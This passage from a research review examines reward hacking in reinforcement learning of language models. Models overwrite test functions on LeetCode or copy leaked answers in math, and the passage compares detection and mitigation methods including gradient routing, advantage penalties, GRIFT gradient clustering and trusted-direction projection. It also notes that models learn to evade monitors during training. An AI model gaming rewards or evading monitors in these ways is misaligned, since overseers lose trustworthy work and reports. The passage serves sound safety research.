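For example, a group might contain two hacks, each with z = 1, and two honest failures that compile, each with z = −1. Without a penalty, rewards of 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5 again give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The additive penalty lowers each hack's reward to 1.5, which is still more than 0.5. Dividing by the group's smaller standard deviation then restores the same advantages, so the penalty has no effect. The multiplicative penalty multiplies each hack's reward by 1 − 2 × 0.73 = −0.46, which gives −1.6. All four advantages change sign, and the update discourages the hacks.

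The size of α matters for the same reason. With α = 1, the multiplicative penalty would leave each hack with a reward of 0.94, still more than an honest failure receives. Wu and Tang measured a hack rate of 84.0% in Phi-4-mini at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2. They credit the multiplicative version's success to its focus on high-reward rollouts, but it probably matters at least as much that this version can push a hack's reward below that of an honest failure.

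The table compares both versions with two alternatives, generation-time suppression and a judge penalty. Generation-time suppression removes the positive component along the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model writes its training rollouts. The judge penalty uses another language model to identify hacks. Wu and Tang measured hack rates with access to the test function and solve rates without it, counting only the first attempt at each problem. HumanEval is a second programming benchmark.

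| Model | Method | Hack rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved | LeetCode solved after training without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Generation-time suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 60.9% | 12.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 61.2% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 58.9% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% | 15.0% |
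| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Generation-time suppression | 53.4% | 3.0% | 44.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Judge penalty | 23.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Additive | 47.8% | 3.0% | 43.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiplicative | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% | 6.8% |

With the multiplicative penalty, both models recovered at least three quarters of the LeetCode solve rate they reached when trained without the loophole. The method also cut Qwen3-4B's hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised its LeetCode solve rate from 11.5% to 20.1%.

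The judge penalty reduced hacking nearly as much without using any direction. Having some information about which rollouts are hacks may therefore matter most, and the shortcut score is one source of it. Suppressing the shortcut direction during generation had only a weak effect, which suggests that a model can learn to hack without much activity along that direction.

The multiplicative penalty barely reduced performance when there was no loophole, but this is weaker evidence of separability than it seems, because the model could keep learning even if the shortcut score were unrelated to correctness. About half of the correct solutions would then lose their reward, but correct solutions would still earn more than failures on average.

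### Where and how the score is read

The score in Advantage Modification must come from hidden states in the response, although Wu and Tang describe it as coming from those at the prompt's last token. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same for every rollout in a group. If the score came from them, all the rollouts would have the same score, every z would be zero, and neither penalty would change anything, but the penalties had large effects. Wu and Tang's analysis of hacking also refers to each rollout's own hidden states.

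The exact position affects what the score means. At the end of a response, the hidden state can reflect the rewritten test function the model has just produced, so a high score might only show that the model recognizes a finished hack. A high score before the model starts writing the test function would be better evidence that the shortcut representation contributes to the hack.

The score is also relative to the group, which is a problem once hacking is common. If all four rollouts are hacks and two have above-average shortcut scores, the multiplicative penalty gives those two negative advantages and the other two positive ones, so training favors hacks with lower scores. Wu and Tang penalize only above-average scores to avoid rewarding a model for suppressing its scores, but GRPO's normalization restores that incentive.

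The direction is stable under ordinary training, but it may not remain a good detector under this pressure. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training, because models learned to evade it.

### Gradient routing and absorption

Gradient routing changes where in the network the model stores what it learns, whereas Advantage Modification changes how much each rollout counts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) uses masks to block or reweight gradients during the backward pass, so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network. To remove an unwanted ability, the method adds neurons, routes gradients from labeled examples of that ability to them during training, and deletes them afterward.

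If the masks cover all the weights the developer will keep, a labeled hack can't change those weights, even if its gradient originally coincided with the task gradient. The method therefore doesn't need to find directions that are already orthogonal. It does need some labels, and it must still handle unlabeled hacks, because their gradients can reach the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues propose that much of what the model learns from unlabeled examples also ends up in the new neurons, an effect they call absorption. In their explanation, labeled examples create useful features in those neurons, and these features then help the model predict related unlabeled examples. This leaves smaller errors to correct, so training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere. In a small test, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to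 write about forests. When some forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed the ability more effectively than leaving the labeled stories out of training, although performance on other stories got worse.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the gradients of the parameters themselves, which interfered less with the rest of training. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, routed the Spanish to a small group of parameters, and then deleted that group. When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabeled, about 144 million Spanish tokens updated all the parameters. After the deletion, the model still performed only about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens.

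To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues measured the size of each example's gradient relative to that of the parameters. Spanish text, processed as if it were unlabeled, mostly updated the designated parameters. But English text updated the other parameters only slightly more than Spanish text did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the directions of these updates, which they did not measure, probably explain why so little Spanish remained.

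### Routing known hacks in reinforcement learning

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required it to return a solution and a function to test that solution. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first method.

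When Ward and colleagues penalized rollouts that the monitor flagged, the model stopped using the detected trick but removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts. With gradient routing, flagged rollouts kept their reward but updated only an adapter that the researchers later deleted. With the adapter in place, the model used the detected trick in up to 38% of rollouts. Without it, all kinds of hacking dropped nearly to zero, and the solve rate on a version of the task without loopholes was about 16 points above the starting model's.

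Ward and colleagues also trained both adapters on every rollout, without routing, and then deleted one. That model solved about as many puzzles but still hacked in about 22% of rollouts, so routing accounted for much of the improvement.

Absorption is only one possible explanation. The model hardly ever tried the undetected tricks in this experiment, perhaps because the detected one already earned full reward, so the deletable adapter had little to absorb. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests on toy tasks, gradient sizes distinguished the two adapters less clearly than they had for Shilov and colleagues.

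Ward and colleagues also modified the Adam optimizer to compute its divisor from the gradients before routing. Otherwise, Adam's rescaling would have canceled the overall effect of switching gradients off in one adapter and doubling them in the other.

### A placebo direction that worked

Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent blog post about routing without labels, whose author tested whether an activation direction could replace the monitor. The test used the first version of the Qwen3-4B benchmark, which Wong, Engels and Nanda released in 2025. Prompts in that benchmark named the test function but did not tell the model that it could redefine the function. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After training, it hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it wrote a correct solution but still redefined the test function.

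The experimenter wrote pairs of hacked and honest solutions and averaged the differences between the model's hidden states on them to get a hack direction. Rollouts that resembled the hacks along this direction updated only a quarantine adapter, which the experimenter deleted before testing. To get the model to start hacking sooner on a single GPU, the experimenter added about four ready-made hacks to each batch of roughly 32 rollouts for the first 30 steps.

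| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after deletion |
|---|---|
| Hacks versus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

A contrast between vampires and werewolves worked, despite having nothing to do with cheating at programming, because the setup had a flaw. The model wrote the honest solutions itself, while many of the hacks came from another source, so a direction could separate them by any difference between the two sources. Each test used only 32 prompts, so a rate of 9.4% amounts to three hacks, and even the random direction may not have been much worse.

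A placebo direction, computed from a meaningful but irrelevant contrast, can expose a flaw that a random vector would miss. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and directions built from real text tend to capture that variation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model, three directions from other sources had effects of 0.61 to 0.67 on a target task, compared with 0.54 for the task's own direction and 0.18 for a random one of the same length. In the paper's Llama model, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09.

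Nadaf's comparison with harmless chat showed that random baselines have the same weakness for gradients. Wu and Tang's directions for verbosity, formality and code style are placebos for detection. Training with one of them in Advantage Modification would test whether the suppression of hacking also depends on the shortcut direction.

### Separating the model's own hacks from its solutions

The experimenter then removed the flaw by using only rollouts that the model had written itself, from the first checkpoint with at least one correct solution and one hack. The test was how well each direction classified rollouts that had not been used to compute it. The score was F0.5, which combines precision P, the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks, with recall R, the share of hacks that are flagged:

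F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

It gives more weight to precision. A classifier with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67, while one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 0.44.

Some directions came from handwritten pairs of solutions and others from pairs the model generated. For comparison, the experimenter fitted directions to the true labels.

| Where the direction was measured | True labels | Model-generated pairs | Handwritten pairs | Vampires versus werewolves |
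|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inputs projected by LoRA's A matrix | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter outputs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No direction found without labels scored above 0.45. For gradients, the placebo scored well above the handwritten pairs and not far below the model-generated ones. The experimenter concluded that the directions were too imprecise for routing, and full training runs supported this conclusion.

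Low label precision may be less of a problem than the experimenter assumed. Shilov and colleagues varied how much Spanish text their labels missed and how much English text they mislabeled as Spanish. When the labels missed some Spanish, routing removed more of it than filtering did under most combinations of errors. In reinforcement learning, however, correct solutions are scarce, and sending them to an adapter that the developer will delete could remove much of the coding skill.

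The score of 0.57 for gradients is the most direct evidence on separability. If hacks and honest solutions produced gradients that differed consistently along one direction, a direction fitted to the true labels should have separated them well. But the score from true labels isn't an upper limit, since the model-generated pairs did better in both adapter measurements. Every direction used the same simple statistic, so a more flexible classifier might do better. Grouping whole gradients, as Wang, Pham and colleagues do with their fingerprints, could also reveal patterns that a single direction can't capture.

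### Initializing adapters along a hack direction

The experimenter also tried to separate the two behaviors without classifying any rollouts. They started the quarantine adapter in the hack direction and the adapter to be kept in the opposite direction, then trained both on every rollout. If absorption works, the quarantine adapter's head start should make it learn most of the hacking.

After 30 training steps, the model hacked 52.9% of the time with both adapters active. With the quarantine adapter deleted, it hacked 19.5% of the time, a relative reduction of 63%, and solved 17.2% of the problems.

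A control with the signs reversed weakens the case for absorption. The kept adapter started in the hack direction, so deleting the other adapter should have left most of the hacking in place. After the deletion, the model hacked only 22% of the time and solved 15% of the problems. The intended arrangement hacked slightly less and solved slightly more problems, but the evaluations were so small that these differences could easily be noise.

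Deleting half of what a model has just learned may reduce hacking regardless of the starting direction. Ward and colleagues saw a similar effect in their model without routing, which hacked in about 22% of rollouts after they deleted an adapter, while a model without any intervention hacked in most. The comparison isn't exact, because they also trained the remaining adapter on separate programming problems that could not be hacked.

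### Why the two sets of results may differ

The choice of metric accounts for some of the gap between an AUC of 0.97 and an F0.5 of 0.45. AUC doesn't depend on how common hacks are, but precision does, and F0.5 is calculated partly from precision. Suppose 5% of rollouts are hacks, and a classifier with an AUC of about 0.97 catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Only about a third of the flagged rollouts would be hacks, and F0.5 would be 0.37. A stricter threshold could raise F0.5 to about 0.7, so the metric alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

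The rollouts also came from different stages of training. Wu and Tang scored rollouts throughout runs in which hacking eventually dominated, usually through print statements. The independent experiment used rollouts from when the first hacks appeared, when a hack may still look much like an honest attempt. Early detection is harder, but a routing method needs it because the weights that will be kept start learning the exploit from the first hacks the method misses.

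The loophole was nearly the same in both cases, but the hacks were more varied in the Qwen benchmark. Some responses skipped the tests, some hardcoded a few answers, and some wrote incorrect tests to fit an incorrect solution. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests is particularly hard to classify, because the benchmark counts it as correct while a direction that responds to rewritten tests would flag it as a hack.

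The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Advantage Modification also worked on Qwen3-4B. But a penalty can succeed with a detector too imprecise for routing, because it only has to make hacks less rewarding on average. It also acts on the whole model, so it can work regardless of which adapter learned the exploit.

### What a readable direction leaves open

A direction that identifies every hack solves the labeling problem, because developers can leave those rollouts out of the update or penalize them. But the remaining rollouts can still teach the exploit. As with refusal, a direction read from hidden states can't show whether they will. The shortcut direction's cosine of 0.99 across training compares two readings of the same sentences, and its AUC compares finished rollouts. Neither measures how an update from honest solutions changes the probability of hacking.

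Experiments with perfect labels come closer to measuring this. In the first version of the Qwen benchmark, its creators checked every rollout against the true tests and dropped all the hacks from the updates. The model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, so it didn't need the exploit to learn the skill. But its hacking rate was 0.9%, slightly higher than before training, and its attempts to overwrite the tests kept increasing. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests had remained in the data. Penalizing the hacks instead of dropping them kept hacking near zero, again with no loss of skill.

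## Update drift and gradient clustering in math training with leaked answers

In the LeetCode experiments, hacked responses contained a rewritten test function that a detector could look for. A model that copies a leaked answer to a math problem can write ordinary-looking reasoning and leave no such trace. Deng and colleagues therefore looked for this exploit in the weight update of a whole training run, while Wang, Pham and colleagues looked for it in the gradients of individual responses. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same leaked-answer problems.

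### The leaked-answer setting

The setting comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025). They selected hard problems from the Big-Math collection, judging difficulty by how often Llama 3 8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. This left 24,379 problems for training and 1,498 for validation and analysis. They put the correct answer and a full stop in front of each question, so that the answer looks like a problem number. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem without cheating, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

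One prompt begins with "0." and describes a chess knight that earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square and loses one carrot with every move. The task is to find how many carrots the knight can have when it returns to its starting square. The trained model calculated a profit of two carrots, expressed some doubt about the route, and then gave the correct maximum, zero. Its response never mentioned the "0." at the start of the prompt.

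Researchers test whether a model depends on the leak by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and running the model again. They label the response a hack if the model is right with the correct leak but wrong with the false one, and honest if it is right both times. This test is stricter than deleting the leak, because the model has to ignore a misleading number. The label depends on two separate responses, so chance differences between them can produce some wrong labels.

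The test works only when researchers already know where the leak is. Wang, Joshi and colleagues proposed TRACE to detect hacking without this knowledge. It cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, forces an immediate answer each time, and measures how early the model can earn the reward. A model that copies the answer can earn it almost from the start. They compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is genuine. On a model that had already learned to hack, TRACE reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) near 1, and the monitor reached about 0.7.

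### Drift in the leading update direction

Deng and colleagues built on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which took the weight updates of models trained with reinforcement learning and kept only the leading component of each singular value decomposition, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. When scaled up to the size of the full update, this component reproduced about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. The direction u₁ also moved along a nearly straight path during training. Deng and colleagues reasoned that if honest learning is this steady, hacking might show up as a departure from the path.

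The experiment used two training runs, one with leaked answers (the hacking run) and one without (the clean run). For each weight matrix, canonical correlation measured how similar the leading output direction u₁ of the update at step 20 was to that of the update at step 80. With one direction in each set, this is the absolute value of the cosine between them. In the clean run, the correlation averaged about 0.8 over layers for nearly every type of matrix. In the hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the correlation in the least similar layers sometimes fell below 0.1. Comparing the top five directions instead of one gave slightly lower values in both runs, but the gap between the runs remained.

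This measures drift within a run, not overlap between the task and the exploit. It compares each run only with its own earlier state, and by step 20 the hacking run may already have been learning both behaviors. The cosine between the clean run's update and the hacking run's update at the same step would measure overlap directly, but Deng and colleagues do not report it.

A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 also requires less change than it may seem to. The update at step 80 includes the update at step 20. If a layer's output moves by 1 along some direction in the first 20 steps and then moves perpendicular to it, a perpendicular movement of 0.75 gives a cosine of 0.8, and 1.33 gives 0.6. The very low values in some layers could also come from two singular values being close. A small change can then reverse their order, which switches the leading direction to a perpendicular one even though neither direction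 has rotated. Comparing the top five directions partly guards against this, and the result suggests that such switches do not explain the whole gap.

Timing is a bigger problem because, with the leak, ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The hacking run therefore had almost no reward left to gain well before the second checkpoint. In a method like GRPO, a group of rollouts that all earn the full reward contributes nothing to the reward gradient. The updates after step 50 would then depend on fewer groups and contain more noise, which could change the leading direction regardless of what the model had learned. A clean run on problems easy enough for the reward to saturate at the same time would show how much of the drift is due to saturation.

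### Training only along trusted directions

Deng and colleagues then tried to prevent hacking by restricting the directions in which training could change the model. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, has three steps:

1. Train briefly on clean data with supervised fine-tuning, and compute the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's change.
2. Keep the K leading output directions as the columns of a matrix U. Give direction i the weight αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K), and put these weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ.
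3. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient matrix G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G.

For example, with K = 2 and singular values of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a column of the gradient has components of 4 and 4 along the trusted directions and 10 along another direction, the method reduces these to 3, 1 and 0. It keeps only a few trusted directions, unlike orthogonal gradient projection for safety training, which removes only a few protected ones.

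Deng and colleagues do not name their optimizer. If they used Adam, it would partly undo the restriction. At rank 1, each entry of G′ is one entry of u multiplied by a number that depends only on the column. Adam's rescaling then cancels everything about u except the signs of its entries, so the step lies along the vector of signs. The cosine between that vector and u is about 0.8 if the entries of u are roughly normally distributed. Adam would also cancel any reduction in the gradient's overall size.

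The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the leak. Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) are existing methods that favor solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the objective.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
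| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training and the projected runs differ greatly after two epochs, but their peaks are close. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have left it only two to four points below the projected runs. Choosing that point requires some clean problems for evaluation, but the trusted directions also require clean data.

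The projection also delayed hacking more clearly than it prevented it. At rank 1, the proxy reward did not saturate within 400 steps, but Deng and colleagues describe the runs at ranks 5 and 10 as free of hacking only up to step 200. Based on their batch settings, an epoch appears to take about 95 steps, so the two-epoch results would come from around step 190, just before step 200.

### Separation or slower learning

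Slower learning could explain these results even if the task and the exploit were not separated. Ordinary training saturated at about step 50, so slowing all learning by a factor of four would delay the exploit's saturation to about step 200, and a factor of more than eight would delay it past step 400. A restriction this tight could easily slow learning that much, because in a layer with 2,048 outputs, a random direction would on average contain 1/2,048 of a gradient's squared length.

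The starting accuracy would help settle the question, but the text does not give it. If the true reward began near 0.5, a model that barely changed would score about as well as the projected models. If it began at 0.3, the projection must have allowed the model to learn the skill while suppressing the exploit, which would be real separation. Wang, Pham and colleagues measured 30.5% at step 10 of a hacking run in the same setting, but that figure can't substitute for the missing starting accuracy because they tested on a different selection of problems and required the model to resist false leaks.

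It would also help to compare against ordinary training with a lower learning rate and against the same projection with random directions. Deng and colleagues, who call their work preliminary, report neither control. The random-direction control matters because an irrelevant direction removed hacking in the LeetCode experiments.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence, though its experiment had no planted exploit and no clean reference data. Every ten steps of GRPO, the researchers reduced the accumulated update to its leading singular component and continued training from there. Training reward was well below that of ordinary GRPO, while test accuracy was only marginally lower. A low-rank restriction can therefore lower training reward much more than test performance, even when nobody has identified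 trusted directions. The experiment isn't a random control, however, because the run's own reward determined which direction was kept.

Brief supervised training also may not reveal the directions that reinforcement learning needs. Cai, Cao and colleagues found that a single direction dominates and moves steadily in reinforcement learning, but not in supervised fine-tuning. Even in reinforcement learning, the leading component recovered somewhat less of the performance early in training, and they suggest this is because the updates had not yet settled into a stable direction. Deng and colleagues mention promising early results from updating the trusted directions during training, which would address this problem if the new directions still came from clean data.

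A low-rank restriction may harm abilities that math scores don't measure. Ye and colleagues also reduced finished updates to their leading pieces in one step. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, instruction following fell from 78.2% to 74.6%, and accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety, fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. Both results were also below those of the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded pieces help preserve other abilities, but part of the damage could instead come from scaling up the remaining piece to the size of the whole update. Deng and colleagues evaluated only math, so their results don't show whether other abilities declined.

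### Penalizing the size of the gradient

Gradient regularization doesn't require any trusted directions. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the model to maximize

J − γ‖a‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, a is its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The update direction is then a − 2γHa, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. The vector Ha is the same kind of acceleration term that appeared in the analysis of benign fine-tuning. To estimate it cheaply, they take a small trial step along a, recompute the gradient on the same responses, and divide the difference by the size of the trial step:

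Ha ≈ [a(θ + εa) − a(θ)] / ε.

They argue that hacks often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a judge model might give a wrong answer a high score because of unusual brackets. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about how much their rewards differ. Their proof links flat solutions to more accurate proxies, but it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise. A language model chooses discrete tokens, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

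Gradient regularization helped most when the model could fool a judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math, with another language model scoring the answers. True accuracy was 1.9% without regularization, 55.5% with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In a similar run with a smaller model, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. When a rule checked the answers instead, gradient regularization raised accuracy only from 72.9% to 75.7%.

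In the leaked-answer setting, gradient regularization only delayed the collapse. Tuning may be part of the reason, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for a good penalty strength in their main comparisons, whereas Deng and colleagues describe no such search. But a leaked answer is also a different kind of loophole from a judge's quirk. Copying it works on every training problem and should keep working after small changes to the weights, so copying probably sits at a broad, flat maximum of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor flat but incorrect maxima. They knew of no proxy reward with such maxima, but the leaked-answer setting looks like a good candidate.

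The formula is consistent with a delay followed by collapse. While an exploit is becoming common, its gradient grows, and the penalty slows the exploit's spread. Once the model uses the exploit nearly all the time, the gradient is small again, so there is little to penalize. The penalty doesn't depend on which behavior is growing, so it would slow a rapidly improving skill in the same way.

### Gradient fingerprints

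Wang, Pham and colleagues' method, GRIFT, tries to sort individual responses into hacks and honest solutions. It works as follows:

1. **Choose the layers.** Run the model on a set of responses and compare the hidden states of each pair of neighboring layers. Select the five layers whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before.
2. **Compute the gradients.** Add LoRA adapters of rank 32 to the attention matrices in those layers. For each response, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the adapter parameters.
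3. **Compress them.** Multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix to get 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. **Cluster them.** Divide the fingerprints into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of two centers and moves the centers until they settle.
5. **Label the clusters.** Have an expert inspect the 16 responses nearest each center, and treat the cluster with more apparent hacks as the hacking cluster. A strong language model played the expert in the experiments.

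The random projection preserves cosines with a typical error of about 0.03, so the compression loses little of the geometry. Choosing layers also helped on logic problems, where F1 was 0.77 to 0.83 with the selected layers and 0.69 to 0.79 with adapters in every layer.

A fingerprint is a compressed version of s, the per-rollout gradient in the earlier GRPO example, and contains no information about the reward. Clustering can therefore separate hacks from honest solutions only if the hacks' gradients share a feature that the honest solutions' gradients lack.

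### How well the clusters matched the hacks

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested the method on math and code with leaked answers, and on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions where a model can earn the reward by guessing. For AR-LSAT, another language model provided the correct labels by checking whether the reasoning was sound. The table gives approximate F1 scores during training, before hacking had taken over:

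| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Code | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| AR-LSAT | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

TRACE did far worse on math than in its original test, probably because the model was only beginning to hack. Wang, Pham and colleagues point out that GRIFT has an advantage over both baselines because it uses a few labels. But those 32 labels only decide which cluster is which, so they don't have to be very accurate. On code, the expert identified the right cluster even though the expert judged 94% to 100% of the inspected responses in the honest cluster to be honest, while only 55% to 59% of responses in that cluster passed the test with false leaks.

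The method failed when hacking became dominant. On math, F1 was 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10, 0.67 at step 15 and 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size. If it divides 100 responses evenly and only eight are honest, the 50 responses in the honest cluster must include at least 42 hacks. Performance on AR-LSAT also declined late in training, because the fingerprints had begun to form three groups instead of two. The method is therefore most useful early in training, when developers can still prevent most of the damage.

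Clustering hidden states from the same layers gave F1 scores of 0.65, 0.66 and 0.61 at the first three checkpoints, so using gradients did help. A linear classifier trained on labeled hidden states scored only 0.49, which is surprisingly low given that clustering did better without labels. In the independent LeetCode experiment, however, directions fitted to the true labels identified hacks better from hidden states than from gradients, so it isn't yet clear that gradients are generally better for detecting exploits.

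The clusters might also partly reflect difficulty. Models need the leak mainly on problems they can't solve, so hacks should be more common among hard problems. Wang, Pham and colleagues found no clear difference in length between hacks and honest responses. Their gradients were also about equally large, with average norms of 0.23 and 0.24 on math at step 5, so the rise in gradient size that Ackermann and colleagues observed would not identify individual hacks here. These checks don't control for difficulty. Clustering a clean model's responses to the same problems would be a useful further control, since it would show whether similar groups appear.

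The gradients of honest responses and hacks can form perfectly separate clusters and still overlap heavily. Suppose every honest response has the gradient (10, 1) and every hack has the gradient (10, −1). K-means would separate them without error because the second coordinate always differs, but their cosine is 0.98 because they share the much larger first coordinate. Projecting out the hack gradient would remove most of that shared component, leaving only about 4% of the gain on the task by the single-step formula.

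### Training on the filtered responses

Developers can use a detector to choose which responses to train on, which requires no projection. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, at step 10 for math and step 20 for code. They sampled new responses to the training problems, kept those with correct final answers, and used GRIFT, TRACE or random selection to choose a subset for supervised fine-tuning.

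In the table, true accuracy on math and code counts only problems that the model solved both when the leaked answer was correct and when it was false. Subtracting true accuracy from accuracy with the correct leak gives a rough estimate of the share of problems the model solved only because of the leak.

| Training | Math, true accuracy | Math, only with leak | Code, true accuracy | Code, only with leak | AR-LSAT accuracy |
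|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to the end | 5.7% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 65.7% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% | 45.6% |
| Then random selection | 32.0% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 38.7% | 48.3% |
| Then TRACE | 35.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| Then GRIFT | 37.1% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 9.5% | 53.5% |

A model trained without the leak reached 48.4% on math and 36.5% on code, so GRIFT recovered over a third of the remaining gap on math and somewhat less on code. Its lead over TRACE on math is inconclusive because each accuracy, measured on 440 test problems, has a standard error of more than two points, about as large as the difference between the methods. The three-point lead on AR-LSAT, which has 230 test questions, is also inconclusive. The result on code is clearer, because random selection and TRACE both left the model worse than before, while GRIFT raised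 true accuracy and cut reliance on the leak by about two thirds.

Reliance on the leak fell much less on math. One reason may be that 12% of the math responses GRIFT selected still failed the test with false leaks, compared with 29% of those TRACE selected. The model had also begun to use the leak before filtering started, and training on honest responses does little to undo this, since the model can solve those problems with or without the leak.

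## When reward training increases the share of exploits

In the LeetCode and leaked-answer experiments, a rare exploit came to dominate training, but other reward errors persist at a low level for hundreds of steps without spreading. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition for when exploits become more common relative to correct solutions in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each response. The condition depends on the angle between the task and exploit gradients, but also on the lengths of those gradients, how common the exploit already is, and the responses that earn no reward.

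### Correct, hacked and rejected responses

Moya and colleagues sort responses into three groups. Correct responses (G) do the task and pass the verifier, hacked responses (H) pass without doing the task, and rejected responses (N) fail. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response.

Designers partly choose what counts as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a verifier error if the designers wanted valid reasoning. The copied answers in the leaked-answer experiments were right, so they count as hacks only if the definition of correct also covers how the model reached them.

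If the model produces correct responses with probability p_G and hacked ones with probability p_H, its acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H. The hacked share, q = p_H / p, is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. The reward depends only on p, so it can rise whether q rises or falls.

The model can get better at the task at first even as the hacked share grows. Suppose the acceptance rate goes from 50% to 80% to 90%, while the hacked share of accepted responses goes from 20% to 40% to 60%. The rate of correct responses rises from 40% to 48%, then falls to 36%. It falls only when the shift toward hacks outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

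Each group also has an average score (s_G, s_H or s_N), which is the gradient of the log of the group's total probability. It equals the average of the log-probability gradients of the group's responses, weighted by how often the model produces each response. In the earlier notation, the task gradient is a = p_G s_G and the exploit gradient is b = p_H s_H. The cosine between a and b therefore equals the cosine between s_G and s_H, but the lengths of a and b also depend on how common each behavior is.

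### Leakage and hack bias

The analysis assumes that training follows the exact reward gradient g in continuous time. Moya and colleagues track the log-odds z = log(p_H / p_G), which rise exactly when the hacked share rises. The gradient of z is s_H − s_G, so

dz/dt = (s_H − s_G)·g.

The reward gradient is the sum of the task and exploit gradients:

g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H].

The probabilities of the three groups always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, which means that g also equals −(1 − p)s_N. Multiplying the first expression for g by 1 − p and the second by p, and adding the results, gives

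g = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)].

Substituting this into the equation for z gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

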